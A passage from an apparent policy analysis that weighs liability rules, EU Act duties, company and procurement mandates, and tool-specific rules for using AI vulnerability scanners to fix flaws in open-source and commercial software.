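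| Company's choice | Cost without a penalty | Cost with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Does not scan | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Scans and repairs the three worst | 40,000 | 210,000 |
| Scans and repairs all 20 | 105,000 | 105,000 |

Without the penalty, the company scans and repairs the three worst flaws. The penalty makes it better off not scanning, so users lose those repairs. A separate penalty of more than 45,000 for not scanning would make repairing all 20 flaws the cheapest choice, but only if the regulator can tell who has scanned.

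Sistany reads the EU Act's rules on handling vulnerabilities as requiring manufacturers to have a process, not to fix a particular flaw before a particular release. That seems to understate them, because the ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities applies to each release. From December 2027, the Act will therefore discourage manufacturers to some degree from looking for vulnerabilities, because finding one can block a release. The Act also requires testing, so not looking is also an offence, but the manufacturer writes the records that an authority can demand.

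Sistany suggests that an auditor, a certification scheme or a buyer could hold an independent record. For open-source components, an authority can more simply scan the public code itself and ask a manufacturer why it missed what the scan found. The Act already lets national authorities jointly check a whole category of products, so they may not need new powers for this.

### Liability, patching costs or standards

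*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, a 2011 paper by August and Tunca, compares three policies for commercial software: making the vendor liable for users' losses, making it bear some of their patching costs, and setting a government minimum for its spending on security. The best choice in their model depends largely on how often attackers strike before a patch exists. If such attacks are rare, standards can do better than making the vendor pay for either losses or patching. If they are common, making the vendor bear part of the patching costs helps only when patching is cheap, and liability for losses is ineffective.

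Liability for losses can also give users less reason to patch, because they expect compensation. The Act sets standards and makes manufacturers provide free updates, and a separate EU directive adds liability by letting injured people claim compensation for defective products, regardless of fault.

In this model, AI scanning probably weakens the case for standards, because attackers with scanners are more likely to strike before a patch exists. Regulators may also know less than companies do about where to set a standard. Making vendors share patching costs looks more promising, provided that patching is cheap, which automatic updates help to ensure. But the model assumes a vendor that sells its software, which a volunteer project doesn't do.

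The main argument for putting duties on companies is that they have both money and some control, while volunteers control the official code but have no money for the work. In the image library example, each company would save only 10 hours by doing a job that takes 40, so none does it. If the work would save a company's customers another 90 hours, and the company also had to answer for their losses, it would do the work even if no other company helped. Anderson's comparison of American and European banks suggests that such liability can work.

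### A mandate on volunteer projects

The most direct mandate would require open-source projects to scan their code, or at least to accept AI-written reports. Scanning might cost volunteers nothing, since Anthropic and others offer it free, but repairs would take far more of their time. At the rates assumed earlier, clearing the flaws Anthropic has reported would take about 92 hours per project.

A duty without funding could easily reduce the number of fixes. Suppose 100 volunteer projects each repair four flaws a year, and all of them already have more reports than they can handle. If ten maintainers quit over the new duty and the others lose a quarter of their security time to paperwork, repairs fall from 400 a year to 270. As TNW puts it, "credits are not maintainers", so free credits would not solve this.

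Such a rule would apply only on paper to a project that refuses AI. Many maintainers live outside any one country's jurisdiction, and an unpaid developer can lawfully stop at any time. If they stopped, their code would stay in the products that use it, with nobody maintaining it. Maintainers who object to AI on principle are probably the most likely to leave. GNOME's proposal to stop depending on projects that refuse AI is a private rule that avoids this problem, since the maintainers can carry on as they like and the people who build on their work decide whether to keep using it.

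In the example of the volunteers with a stake of 5,000, someone had to pay them, do the work for them or make them liable. Liability is the worst of these options, and the European Union was right to leave the volunteers out of the Act.

### A mandate on companies that ship the code

The EU Act comes closest to this model, and a government could make scanning an explicit part of it. If each of a thousand components took 40 hours to scan and repair, as the image library does, a company doing all of them on its own would need 40,000 hours, or about 21 years of one person's work. The true figure should be lower, because many components are much smaller than that library. If a thousand companies used the same components and divided the list, each would have to scan and repair only one.

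The Act encourages sharing by requiring companies to send their fixes to the maintainer. It also allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or other third parties can have an open-source component assessed. One assessment could serve every manufacturer that uses the component, and it would not need the maintainers' consent. However, the Act does not require anyone to pay for an assessment.

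Without coordination among companies, the mandate could overwhelm the maintainers it is meant to spare. If a thousand companies each reported the same flaw to the library's two volunteers, handling the reports at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, six times as long as the original work. A clearinghouse such as Akrites would help, and a law could count a report to a clearinghouse as a report to the maintainer.

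A mandate on companies reaches the code of a project that refuses AI, although it can't change the project's policy. A firm that sells a computer with GNOME's Loupe installed would have to repair a known flaw in its own copy and tell the maintainer about it. The Act doesn't require the firm to use AI to write that report. If the maintainer rejects the patch, other users stay exposed unless their own suppliers act. Some companies will replace components whose maintainers ignore reports. That can improve security, but it may also push companies to judge projects only by how many updates they publish.

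This mandate is the most likely of the three to produce fixes, because the company has to repair a flaw or stop selling the product. A duty limited to scanning would produce only findings, and volunteers would have to deal with most of them.

### A mandate on government buyers

A government can also require its agencies to buy only software whose makers scan it and fix the vulnerabilities they find. The government would pay for this through higher prices. If the work costs a vendor 500,000 and 50 agencies buy the product, each might pay another 10,000. The vendor's private customers would get the same safer release, probably without paying for it, but this free-riding would do no harm because the agencies would cover the cost. Small vendors may stop bidding if the paperwork costs more than the contract is worth.

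The United States has moved part of the way toward a mandate. Directive 26-04 requires agencies to review their contracts to see what has to change, though it does not bind contractors directly. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules on detecting and evaluating vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December 2026. Sistany considers procurement the fastest route because it needs no new legislation, and wants buyers to ask for release coverage, the share of known flaws that a vendor fixed before shipping.

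A contract that requires proof of a scan will produce scan reports. To reward repairs, buyers can ask for release coverage, as long as they also require the vendor to disclose how widely it searched. Large buyers can check the vendor's claims by scanning the open-source parts themselves and comparing the results. Deadlines alone may not be enough, since organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025.

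A government purchasing rule, like a company mandate, reaches a project that refuses AI scanning indirectly, through the vendor that ships its code. It doesn't reach software that no government buys, such as many games and the software in many cheap home devices. It also doesn't reach free software that agencies download without a contract, because there is no vendor to hold to the rule unless an agency pays someone to support the software.

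### Should a rule name the tool?

A mandate that named AI scanning would be easy to check, but it could quickly become outdated. AI models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark to over 85% in less than two years, while the EU took three years between adopting its Act and applying most of it. A law drafted in early 2025 around the scanners available then would have required companies to use tools that missed more than 80% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities. A company could also keep running an outdated scanner and claim that it had complied.

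Naming a tool in the law would also make compliance depend on a few suppliers. TNW reports that Europe got access to Claude Mythos only after a standoff, and that customers who scan with Mythos 5 receive its findings without direct access to the model. If a law required the strongest scanner available, a dispute between governments could make compliance impossible.

The objection is weaker against a rule that specifies a result. A regulator could require that a new product contain no serious flaw that a widely available open-weight model finds in a reasonable search. The requirement would tighten automatically as models improve, and because attackers can use the same models, it would cover the flaws they could find soonest. It would be harder to apply than a rule that names a tool, because two runs of the same model may find different flaws and a product that passes in March could fail in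 June. Regulators could deal with the first problem by fixing the model and the size of the search for each year, and with the second by giving companies a set time to repair what a newer model finds.
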